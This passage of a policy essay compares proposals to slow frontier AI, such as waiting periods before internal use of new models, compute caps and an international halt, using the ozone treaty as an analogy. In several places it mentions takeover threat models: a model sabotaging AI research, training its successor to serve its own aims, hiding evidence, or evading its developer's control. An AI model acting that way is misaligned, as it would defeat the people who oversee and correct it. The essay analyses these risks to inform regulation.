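A legislature would set the number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Wang would raise it because more capable models may have problems that short tests miss, such as problems in the behaviour of large swarms of agents, or of agents that remember earlier work and pursue a task for a long time.

The developer can keep training a checkpoint during the wait. Wang considered blocking this too, but decided against it because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up training. Improvements in method would also accumulate during the halt, so capabilities might jump when training resumed. The wait therefore delays the use of new models but doesn't prevent it. A company that files checkpoints continually would always work with a model at least 10 days old under a 10-day wait, and about three months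 old under a 90-day wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had earlier sketched a much stricter version in which only models trained at least nine months ago could assist AI research.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some test, the last model to complete its wait scored 100, and the company then trains models that score 102, 104 and 106. The model that scores 106 has to wait, because it is six points above 100. If the law compared each model with the one just before it, every step would be two points and the company would never have to wait. The rule also has an absolute capability floor, which exempts weak models.

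Developers would initially decide for themselves whether a model is covered. A developer that treats a model as exempt and later finds that it was not would face a penalty, which Wang leaves "to be determined". That penalty would be hard to set. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the model may have been doing research for weeks, and no fine can undo that work. A company might find a small penalty worth paying, but a very large one would give a company that discovers its own mistake a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

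| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | Wang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Clock starts | After training | After training | When the developer files the hash |
| What the company may not do | Use the model to improve future frontier models | Use the model for research to make future models more capable | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing |
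| Who can lengthen it | A qualified agency | Anthropic | A legislature |

Wang's waiting period starts out the shortest but blocks the most. It would also be easier to police in one respect, because an auditor would not have to decide whether a given piece of coding counted as capabilities research.

### The political argument, tested on ozone

Behind these proposals is an argument about politics, which comes down to four premises:

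1. A small first step costs little, so companies and governments will accept it.
2. Common rules remove the penalty for going first.
3. Regulators and auditors learn their job before the limit becomes demanding.
4. A standing power to tighten avoids a new political fight each time.

The list and the comparisons with the ozone treaty that follow are a reading made here, not one that Amodei or Wang offers.

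The early ozone cuts were cheap for a reason that may not apply to AI. Changing the propellant in spray cans cost European companies little and still removed a substantial tonnage of ozone-depleting chemicals from the market. A waiting period disrupts AI companies little because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind, but the less a wait disrupts a company, the less it slows the company down. Amodei's comments on the pretraining delay suggest that a limit strong enough to slow companies would not feel small to them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wrote, "A six-week delay is very substantial." The leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

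A rule might cost companies little money even if it delays their work. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research, and argues that this would not cripple their revenue. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on its capability index. Under Brinton's rule, the company could close that gap by releasing its models sooner. Earlier releases would make the state of the art more visible, but the rule could also push companies to release models before they were ready.

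The history of CFCs fits the claim about going first fairly well. American manufacturers had been under a national ban on most CFC sprays since 1978 and wanted their foreign rivals to face a limit too. Anthropic is in a similar position. It waits 14 days on its own and asks for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90. The difference is a rough guide to how much the company thinks it can do alone. But Anthropic can drop its experiment at any time, which American manufacturers could not do under the 1978 ban, and its interest in common rules lasts only as long as its own restraint.

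Amodei also gives a reason to think that going first hurts a company less than the argument assumes. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", good practices spread through hiring, because new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in it. Deutscher reports that within hours of the November essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a step similar to the pretraining delay with their own next flagship model. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not punish the announcement, but one morning of trading is poor evidence, especially for a stock that had dipped below its offer price the week before.

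The ozone record helps the gradualists most by showing that a slow start leaves time to learn. The expert panels delivered their first reports four years before the 20% cut was due. Auditors of AI companies would likewise have a lot to work out, such as how to compare two models' capabilities and what they would catch in a 30-day test but miss in a 10-day one. Even Lifland, who thinks 14 days is far too short, sees some value in it as practice.

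AI regulators would have much less time, though. An auditor who learned to test one year's models would face quite different ones the next, whereas CFC-12 was the same molecule in 1993 as in 1987. Companies would also have less reason to help. Firms that used CFCs helped the panels because they faced cuts on fixed dates. An AI company facing a 10-day wait with no scheduled increase would not be under that pressure, and would do better not to reveal whether it could tolerate a 90-day wait.

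This weakness also affects the power to tighten. Governments quickly turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out, which strongly supports giving somebody such a power. But the 1987 schedule also tightened by default, unless a large majority stopped it. Amodei's wait stays at its opening length until an agency acts, and Wang's stays at 10 days until a legislature does, so anyone who prefers a weak limit only has to prevent a decision. A closer copy of the ozone design would write the increases into the law, for example 10 days in the first year, 30 in the second and 90 in the third, unless the legislature voted to stop them.

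The power to adjust the ozone schedule also covered only the chemicals already listed in the treaty, so adding HFCs required an amendment. An agency with power over the length of the wait would face the same problem if companies found a valuable use of new models that the law did not cover. It could lengthen the wait, but it would need Congress to apply the wait to the new use.

### Support, and the fight over the leaked bill

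Support for common limits grew during the autumn of 2026, though much of it was for coordination in general, not for a schedule that starts small. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five signers, from New York, Illinois and California, were the lead lawmakers behind what they consider the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and outsiders to be able to verify it. They turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a substitute for legislation.

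The lawmakers agree that companies need to move together. But their statement gives no numbers, and they call for more than a short wait. They want the companies to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. Nine days later, Amodei's first essay won quick agreement from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh. The essay proposed no particular wait, so they too were responding to a general call to slow down.

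Anthropic's position became more awkward in October, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

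The last provision was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it published the framework on which it based the draft. The Decoder reported that Anthropic then wanted Congress to override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino wrote that ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

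The dispute matters for the gradual approach because critics thought the bill was a small first step that would prevent later ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Congress was unusually open to regulating AI, and that a weak law could end that openness and forestall stronger rules. Ozone regulation has examples of both a first step that stalled and one that led to stricter limits. The European Community's early controls still left producers room to grow when the Montreal talks began, while the 1987 treaty included a way to tighten its limits. If that provision explains the difference, a short initial wait is less of a danger than a law with no way to lengthen it.

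By November 30, Amodei's public position on state law was closer to the critics'. He argued that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also argued that complying with federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the leaked draft, strongly agreed on both points. A bill would still have to specify which state rules it overrode, since Amodei would let states go further only in "most areas".

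## The case that small steps are too slow

Some of the people who most want AI research to stop also like the waiting period. Lifland called the idea promising the day after Amodei's November essay appeared, but objects that the waiting period would gain only a few months when the world needs years.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and seldom mentions international agreements. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue what people intend), even with AI helping on the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so an American law alone cannot provide enough time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible,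 partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon with no idea where the edge is, when the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. Amodei's first essay sounded to him like an offer to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After the second essay, with its 14-day experiment, Häggström revised the 50 to 85.

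### Stronger limits

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes the best-known stronger version of the waiting period. Companies could do AI research only with models that finished training "perhaps 9 months" earlier. A company that finished a model on March 1 could sell it in April but could not use it for research until December 1. On March 1, its researchers could use no model newer than those finished the previous June.

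This would reverse the usual order, in which a company's own researchers get a new model before the public does. The group thinks this would help society respond. The rule would also delay the point when a model is both capable of sabotaging AI research and in a position to do it, for instance by training the next model to serve its own aims. How much the rule slows research depends on how much AI speeds it up, so anyone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will be rapid should mind the rule less.

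The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to guarantee early public release. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) accepts Amodei's waiting period but adds that the public must have had a model for at least 90 days before that model may help build its successor.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about its own rule. Much of the delay from a constant lag comes while models are still fairly weak, but the group would rather have it later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with safety work. It therefore considers a limit on measured risk ideal, if governments could find assessors able to run one. In August, some members also thought that slowing AI aggressively right away was clearly good, while others thought it neutral or only weakly good. Lifland takes a harder line in a December reply on the group's behalf.

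Another option is to cap the share of compute that a company may spend on making its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap as equal to or slightly better than a deployment lag. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long run.

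The strongest limit is a halt by treaty. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, ban research that leads towards superintelligence and monitor AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using existing AI. The text is an illustration, and Scher and colleagues expect that in practice governments would spread its contents over several agreements. It leaves many details for later, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle the specifics of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

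In 1987 the ozone negotiators agreed on how to count CFCs and who had to cut them, but left open how deep the cuts would eventually go. Scher and colleagues instead start with a prohibition and leave much of how to implement it for later. This order makes sense if the first version of a limit has to work, but it requires governments to accept the hardest part at the outset.

### What a waiting period would delay

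Gould and Bostock tried to measure how much Amodei's waiting period would slow AI down. They used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait between the end of an AI model's training and its first use in research delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

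The delays are short because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did, and the company must wait 60 days before using each new model.

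1. During the wait, the staff do 60 days of research with the old model.
2. With the new model, the same work would have taken 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 days.
3. The wait therefore costs 20 days, or 60 × (1 − 1/1.5).

The total depends on how much each model speeds up research and on how many generations of models there are before superintelligence:

| Toy example: speed-up from each new model | Days lost per generation | 3 generations | 6 generations | 10 generations |
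|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5.5 | 16 | 33 | 55 |
| 1.5 times | 20 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| 2 times | 30 | 90 | 180 | 300 |
| 3 times | 40 | 120 | 240 | 400 |

Six generations at a speed-up of 1.5 times come out close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days, but the match doesn't confirm their figure, because both inputs are made up. The formula is more useful for showing the limits of a short wait. Each generation can lose at most the 60 days of the wait, so even if every new model were infinitely fast, six generations would lose 360 days, just short of Amodei's extra year. At a speed-up of 1.5 times, gaining a year over six generations would require a wait of about six months per generation.

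The delay depends mostly on how much faster research becomes in total, and less on the number of generations. Six steps that each make research 1.5 times as fast make it about 11 times as fast overall, and companies would lose about 120 days. If they reached the same speed in about 26 steps of 1.1 times, they would lose about 140 days, as long as each wait ended before the next began.

By the same formula, the nine-month rule would cause a delay of about a year and a half over six generations. The real delay would probably be longer, because a company may train several better models in nine months, which would leave its researchers more than one generation behind.

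Häggström makes a similar calculation for the 14-day wait. Six generations at 14 days each take 84 days, less than three months. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days because Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that no progress happens during the wait. Häggström also thinks six may be a gross overestimate of how many generations remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI.

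Lifland published separate estimates for earlier milestones. These and the others compare as follows:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6-week pause in pretraining (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
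| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute (Larsen and Dean) | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

Amodei called the six-week pause in the top row very substantial, but it hardly matters in Lifland's modelling because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the pause's effect.

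The waiting-period estimates agree well, but they are not independent, because Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project and Gould and Bostock used its model. If that model overestimates how much AI speeds up research, it overestimates the delays too. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, and those for the 60- to 90-day wait rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its models a little at a time might seldom have to wait, unless the law closed that loophole as Wang's proposal does.

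### Mistakes that governments can correct

The first ozone limits were also too weak, and the delay in strengthening them let through a good deal of extra ultraviolet light. But the governments that set them kept all their power to set stronger ones, and within three years they had agreed to end CFCs altogether.

Losing control of AI might leave nobody able to put it right. The AI Futures Project argues, without referring to ozone, that checking after the event is no use when "a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". It suggests some early signs that this had happened, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or a government that can no longer shut down an AI company. By then, a power to lengthen the waiting period would be useless. The ozone treaty's reviews, held at least every four years, depend on the parties still being in charge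 at the next one.

As an illustration, the group supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good American regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to roughly a 1% risk per company per month, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Nobody has measured the 75% or the 40%, but they show why the group would not be content with even good national rules.

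How much this counts against small steps depends on timing, because a weak early limit need not lead to disaster if somebody tightens it before anything irreversible happens. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the researcher Paul Christiano said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that it had no influence on the content. On Decker's timing, a 10-day wait that began in 2027 could be raised to 90 days well before the danger arrived. On Christiano's, AI might take over before anyone lengthened the wait at all.

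AI may also give warnings, as the ozone hole did, and the attack on Hugging Face was arguably one. A series of small failures would give gradualists the evidence they need to tighten a limit in time. But a large failure could come first, and a model able to sabotage research might also be able to hide the evidence.

### Lengthening the limit, or getting a halt

Gradualists can answer that a short wait could be lengthened later, since Wang and Amodei both allow for longer ones. Lifland also wants a longer wait, so on this point the two sides differ mainly about how long the wait should be at the start.

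The speed of tightening limits may matter more than the power to tighten them. The first adjustments to the ozone schedule took at least 14 months from the required notice to their entry into force. In the AI Futures Project's example, AI progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually every mental task. A body that moved at the pace of the ozone treaty would get one change into force in that time. A single American agency could probably move faster, but it would still have to notice the problem, decide on a new limit and perhaps defend it in court.

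A more awkward reply is that a halt may be unachievable. Amodei calls one infeasible. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty for governments that have recognised the dangers of superintelligence and want to prevent it, and the major governments have not reached that point.

The AI Futures Project says a temporary halt within one country would be technically simple. The government would order the frontier companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, so they could keep earning money from existing models but could not train new ones. The rule would have gaps, because companies might stockpile training data beforehand and people could still find ways to run models more cheaply. But the group thinks the American government could impose such limits with little preparation.

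An international halt would be much harder to arrange. At least two governments would have to agree on the auditors, and without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. But the group estimates that an international slowdown can gain several years or even decades, compared with about a year at most for an American one.

A long halt also brings a danger that a short wait largely avoids. The group acknowledges that chips would pile up during the halt, and that if the agreement then broke down, companies could use them all at once and AI could advance even faster than it would have without the agreement. The group's own plan for an international deal includes a threat by each side to destroy the other's computing hardware. There was no comparable buildup with CFCs. A country that left the ozone treaty could reopen its factories, but it would not have had a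 decade's worth of new ones ready to use.

### Whether one company should stop alone

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started an argument about what companies should do if no agreement comes. His essay "Against SURA" attacks the view that people, companies and countries that take the danger seriously must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the view holds that careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, that their worried employees, including those who work on safety, must resign, and that a worried country must restrict AI even if its rivals carry on.

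Alexander is not defending full speed. In a later reply, quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander names a mutual pause that includes governments as the first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies as the second. The dispute is about the fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

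1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that do not.
2. Shortly before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

If this is the most likely way for things to go well, a careful company that stops today gives up the lead that the plan depends on. Decker adds that monitoring and delay are expensive, and a company can afford them only while it is ahead. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

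Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that anybody can use this reasoning, which amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys and we should therefore build it first. Buterin thinks this leads to the same behaviour as open nationalism about AI, despite the very different tone. Buterin argues that a good rule of conduct would make the world better if everyone followed it, and the world is not safer when every company that trusts itself speeds up. Alexander answers that bargaining is the plan's first priority, but accepts the risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on their pause, which is a large concession because the plan is simply a race without step 2.

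Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes come by way of Plan C. They disagree about whether stopping hurts Plan C. Mowshowitz thinks extreme versions of a stop could, but expects reasonable ones to help on balance, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep building something that might kill everyone. In an essay on Amodei's proposals, Mowshowitz adds that a company can spread good practices from second place. Amodei concedes this, which weakens one reason for protecting the lead.

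Häggström rests the case on the moral rule that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. Alexander doubts that a lone stop would be such a chance. If a less careful company reached the same point two months later, the stop would have gained two months and put that company in charge. The size of that effect depends on how far behind the others are and how much they learn from the leader. The gap between countries may be wide. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI compute. But the gap between the leading American companies is a few months at most.

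Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one frontier company stop its training runs, and possibly its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If the other companies did not follow, it would start training again. The company would lose some ground but would not lose the race by pausing indefinitely. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals.

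Irving also questions promising to pause if others do, which seems safer. A company that makes this promise must eventually decide from ambiguous evidence about its rivals whether the condition has been met, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Anthropic's position has been conditional in this way since June. If every leading developer waits for proof about the others, none will stop, even if all are sincere.

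## The case against binding limits

Each company is waiting for the others to slow down first, and a law could end this stand-off by binding all of them at once. Opponents include advisers to President Trump, who want the companies to regulate themselves, and people who doubt that automated research will speed up AI enough to need a limit. Some critics of the industry want binding rules but object to the ones the companies propose.

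### Rules that favour their authors

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. He wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that sells $20 billion of AI services, but half of revenue for one that sells $40 million. The small company may close or sell itself to a large one, which then has one fewer competitor.

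How much this objection matters depends on whom the law covers. The draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress in October set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs, the number of calculations used to train a model. Leading models now take about 100 times as many, or 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks wrote at the time that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A higher threshold would therefore answer much of the objection. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. That is a reason to test small models, but it has little to do with limiting automated research at the frontier.

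The charge also fits audits better than it fits the waiting period. A company well behind the frontier would not have to wait, so the rule would help it catch up with the leaders rather than protect them. Self-interest is a good reason to read a company's proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. American CFC makers also wanted limits that would bind their rivals, and those limits still protected the ozone layer.

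Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but points out that all of his September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry without letting the industry design the rules, and agrees with Lina Khan that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive.

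The embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei modeled them on supervisors inside banks, who are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn that much from the company's own backers are hardly independent, and those who earn a fifth of it will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen. Anthropic cancelled one of METR's planned checks halfway through, which gives this some support.

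Karpf was writing in September, when Amodei was offering evaluators voluntarily. The November outline would make them a legal requirement. That meets the demand for government force but doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators. A regulator could charge the companies a fee and pay the evaluators itself, as the American regulator of national banks does with its examiners. So Karpf's argument counts against limits that the companies design and police themselves, and if anything it supports binding ones.

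Sacks has also asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is a fair point for a single company, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its 14-day wait. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground, and rivals that agree to hold back may break the laws against collusion. Amodei's answer is that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

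### The cost of delay

Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI can make other diseases treatable, as earlier research did for these two, then people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

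In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without far better medicine. For people now living, it can therefore make sense to accept a considerable risk of catastrophe. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully.

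A rough calculation shows how much the length of the delay matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is generous to the objection. The last column gives the reduction in the risk of AI killing everyone (about 8.2 billion people) at which a delay saves as many lives as it costs:

| Delay to superintelligence | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points |
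|---|---|---|
| 37 days (estimate for a 14-day wait) | 3 million | 0.04 |
| 126 days (estimate for a 60-day wait) | 10 million | 0.13 |
| 1 year | 30 million | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 300 million | 3.7 |

By this calculation, someone who thinks the total risk is 1% could accept a one-year delay if it removed nearly half of that risk, but could not accept a ten-year halt even if it removed all of it. The AI Futures Project could easily accept ten years, because good regulation cuts the risk by 35 percentage points in its illustration. The calculation ignores future generations, and including them would favour caution.

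It also assumes that a delay to AI research delays every cure by the same amount, which is probably too pessimistic, because clinical trials take years however fast AI becomes. Anthropic's own wait would not stop biologists from using a new model on the first day. A halt to training would delay cures more, because nobody would have the new model.

Binding limits also have an economic cost. Spending on data centres has sped up American growth and lifted the stock market (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to Parekh, a cap on compute would directly cut demand for chips, while thresholds based on a model's capabilities would not. Amodei suggested both in September and now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

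Any limit that works delays AI development, and the harm from that delay counts against the limit. Good design can reduce the harm per month of delay, but can't eliminate it.

### The lead over China

An American law would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. On the estimates for a 60-day wait, American companies would lose 126 days, which is about a third of a twelve-month lead and more than two-thirds of a six-month one. This objection applies even if China's government isn't reckless, because Chinese developers would only have to keep working at their normal speed. The United States might not be able to regain the lost months. Lifland starts from the same worry in calling for an international deal.

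In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands. If they worked, they could win back some of the time lost to a delay. But the government could also pass them without imposing a delay and keep a longer lead, so they show only that the country could tolerate a delay, which would still have to be worthwhile in itself.

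Some of Amodei's other principles would protect the lead over China. A company that failed a mock cyberattack would learn that China could steal its newest model, and a lead of several months is worth little if a rival can copy the files. The China objection therefore counts against every purely national limit on speed, but hardly at all against rules on security and testing. It would be much weaker if China accepted a similar limit.

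### Rules written before the danger is understood

Lawmakers have to describe a danger before they can regulate it, and in AI the description goes out of date quickly. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would have covered only the very largest models of 2023. By late 2026 it also covers models trained with a hundredth of the compute used at the frontier. Raising the threshold as the frontier moves creates the opposite problem. Better methods get more out of the same compute, so a model below the new threshold may be more capable than the models that worried people when they set the old threshold.

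Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think policymakers facing this much uncertainty should favour resilience, meaning measures that help society absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, over measures that help only if one forecast is right. They also warn that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate it in fewer hands and make society more fragile, so a mistaken rule can do more harm than no rule.

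The ozone treaty suggests a partial reply, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss it in this context. The 1987 list left out two important solvents, and governments added them three years later. The first rule had the wrong target, but this did limited damage because governments could change the rule and because the harm built up over decades. AI regulators might not have that long to correct a mistake.

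Some rules also help people understand the danger. The risk assessments and incident reports in Amodei's outline would be useful even if nobody knew in advance which risk was the worst. The objection applies more strongly to the thresholds for blocking a model. Amodei would leave these to a qualified agency, which could revise them faster than Congress could but would have a great deal of discretion. According to Parekh, the thresholds and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

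The objection is strongest against fixed numbers in a statute, weaker against a rule that an agency can revise, and weakest against reporting requirements.

### Doubts that automated research will speed progress up

Some sceptics question the premise of all these proposals, that automating AI research could make progress run away. Ege Erdil, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), expects a shortage of compute for experiments to prevent this. Even if a company had a million automated researchers, they would have to share the same limited supply of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the number of AI papers has grown exponentially without clear evidence that progress has kept up, partly because researchers crowd around popular ideas. Automated researchers might also crowd around popular ideas.

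Amdahl's law puts numbers on the queue. Let *w* be the share of a research project spent waiting for experiments to run, and let AI make everything else *s* times as fast. The whole project then becomes 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*) times as fast:

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 2 times as fast | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
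| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If waiting takes up half the time, even infinitely fast AI researchers can only double the pace.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on *w* from a measured speed-up. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has about doubled, from which Cotra calculates that the company is finding better methods two to three times as fast as before. If AI caused all of that increase with no extra compute per experiment, waiting could have taken up no more than a third to a half of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that experiments already hold research back severely. However, METR's estimate is uncertain, and AI may account for only part of the change.

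The measurements are a weaker guide to the future. A company where waiting takes up half the time would double its pace and then stop accelerating, but until then its results would look the same as those of a company about to go much faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. AI can also shorten the wait by reducing the compute that experiments need, as Claude did on Anthropic's test of training code. Nobody has settled how far extra labour can replace compute.

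If the sceptics are right, a waiting period would be mostly unnecessary, but it would also delay research very little, because each new model would speed research up only slightly. A cap on compute or a halt to training would be a heavy burden whether or not they are right, so their doubts are a stronger argument against those measures.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release; 17 months earlier, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which placed requirements on developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

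The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Trump signed it along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

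1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
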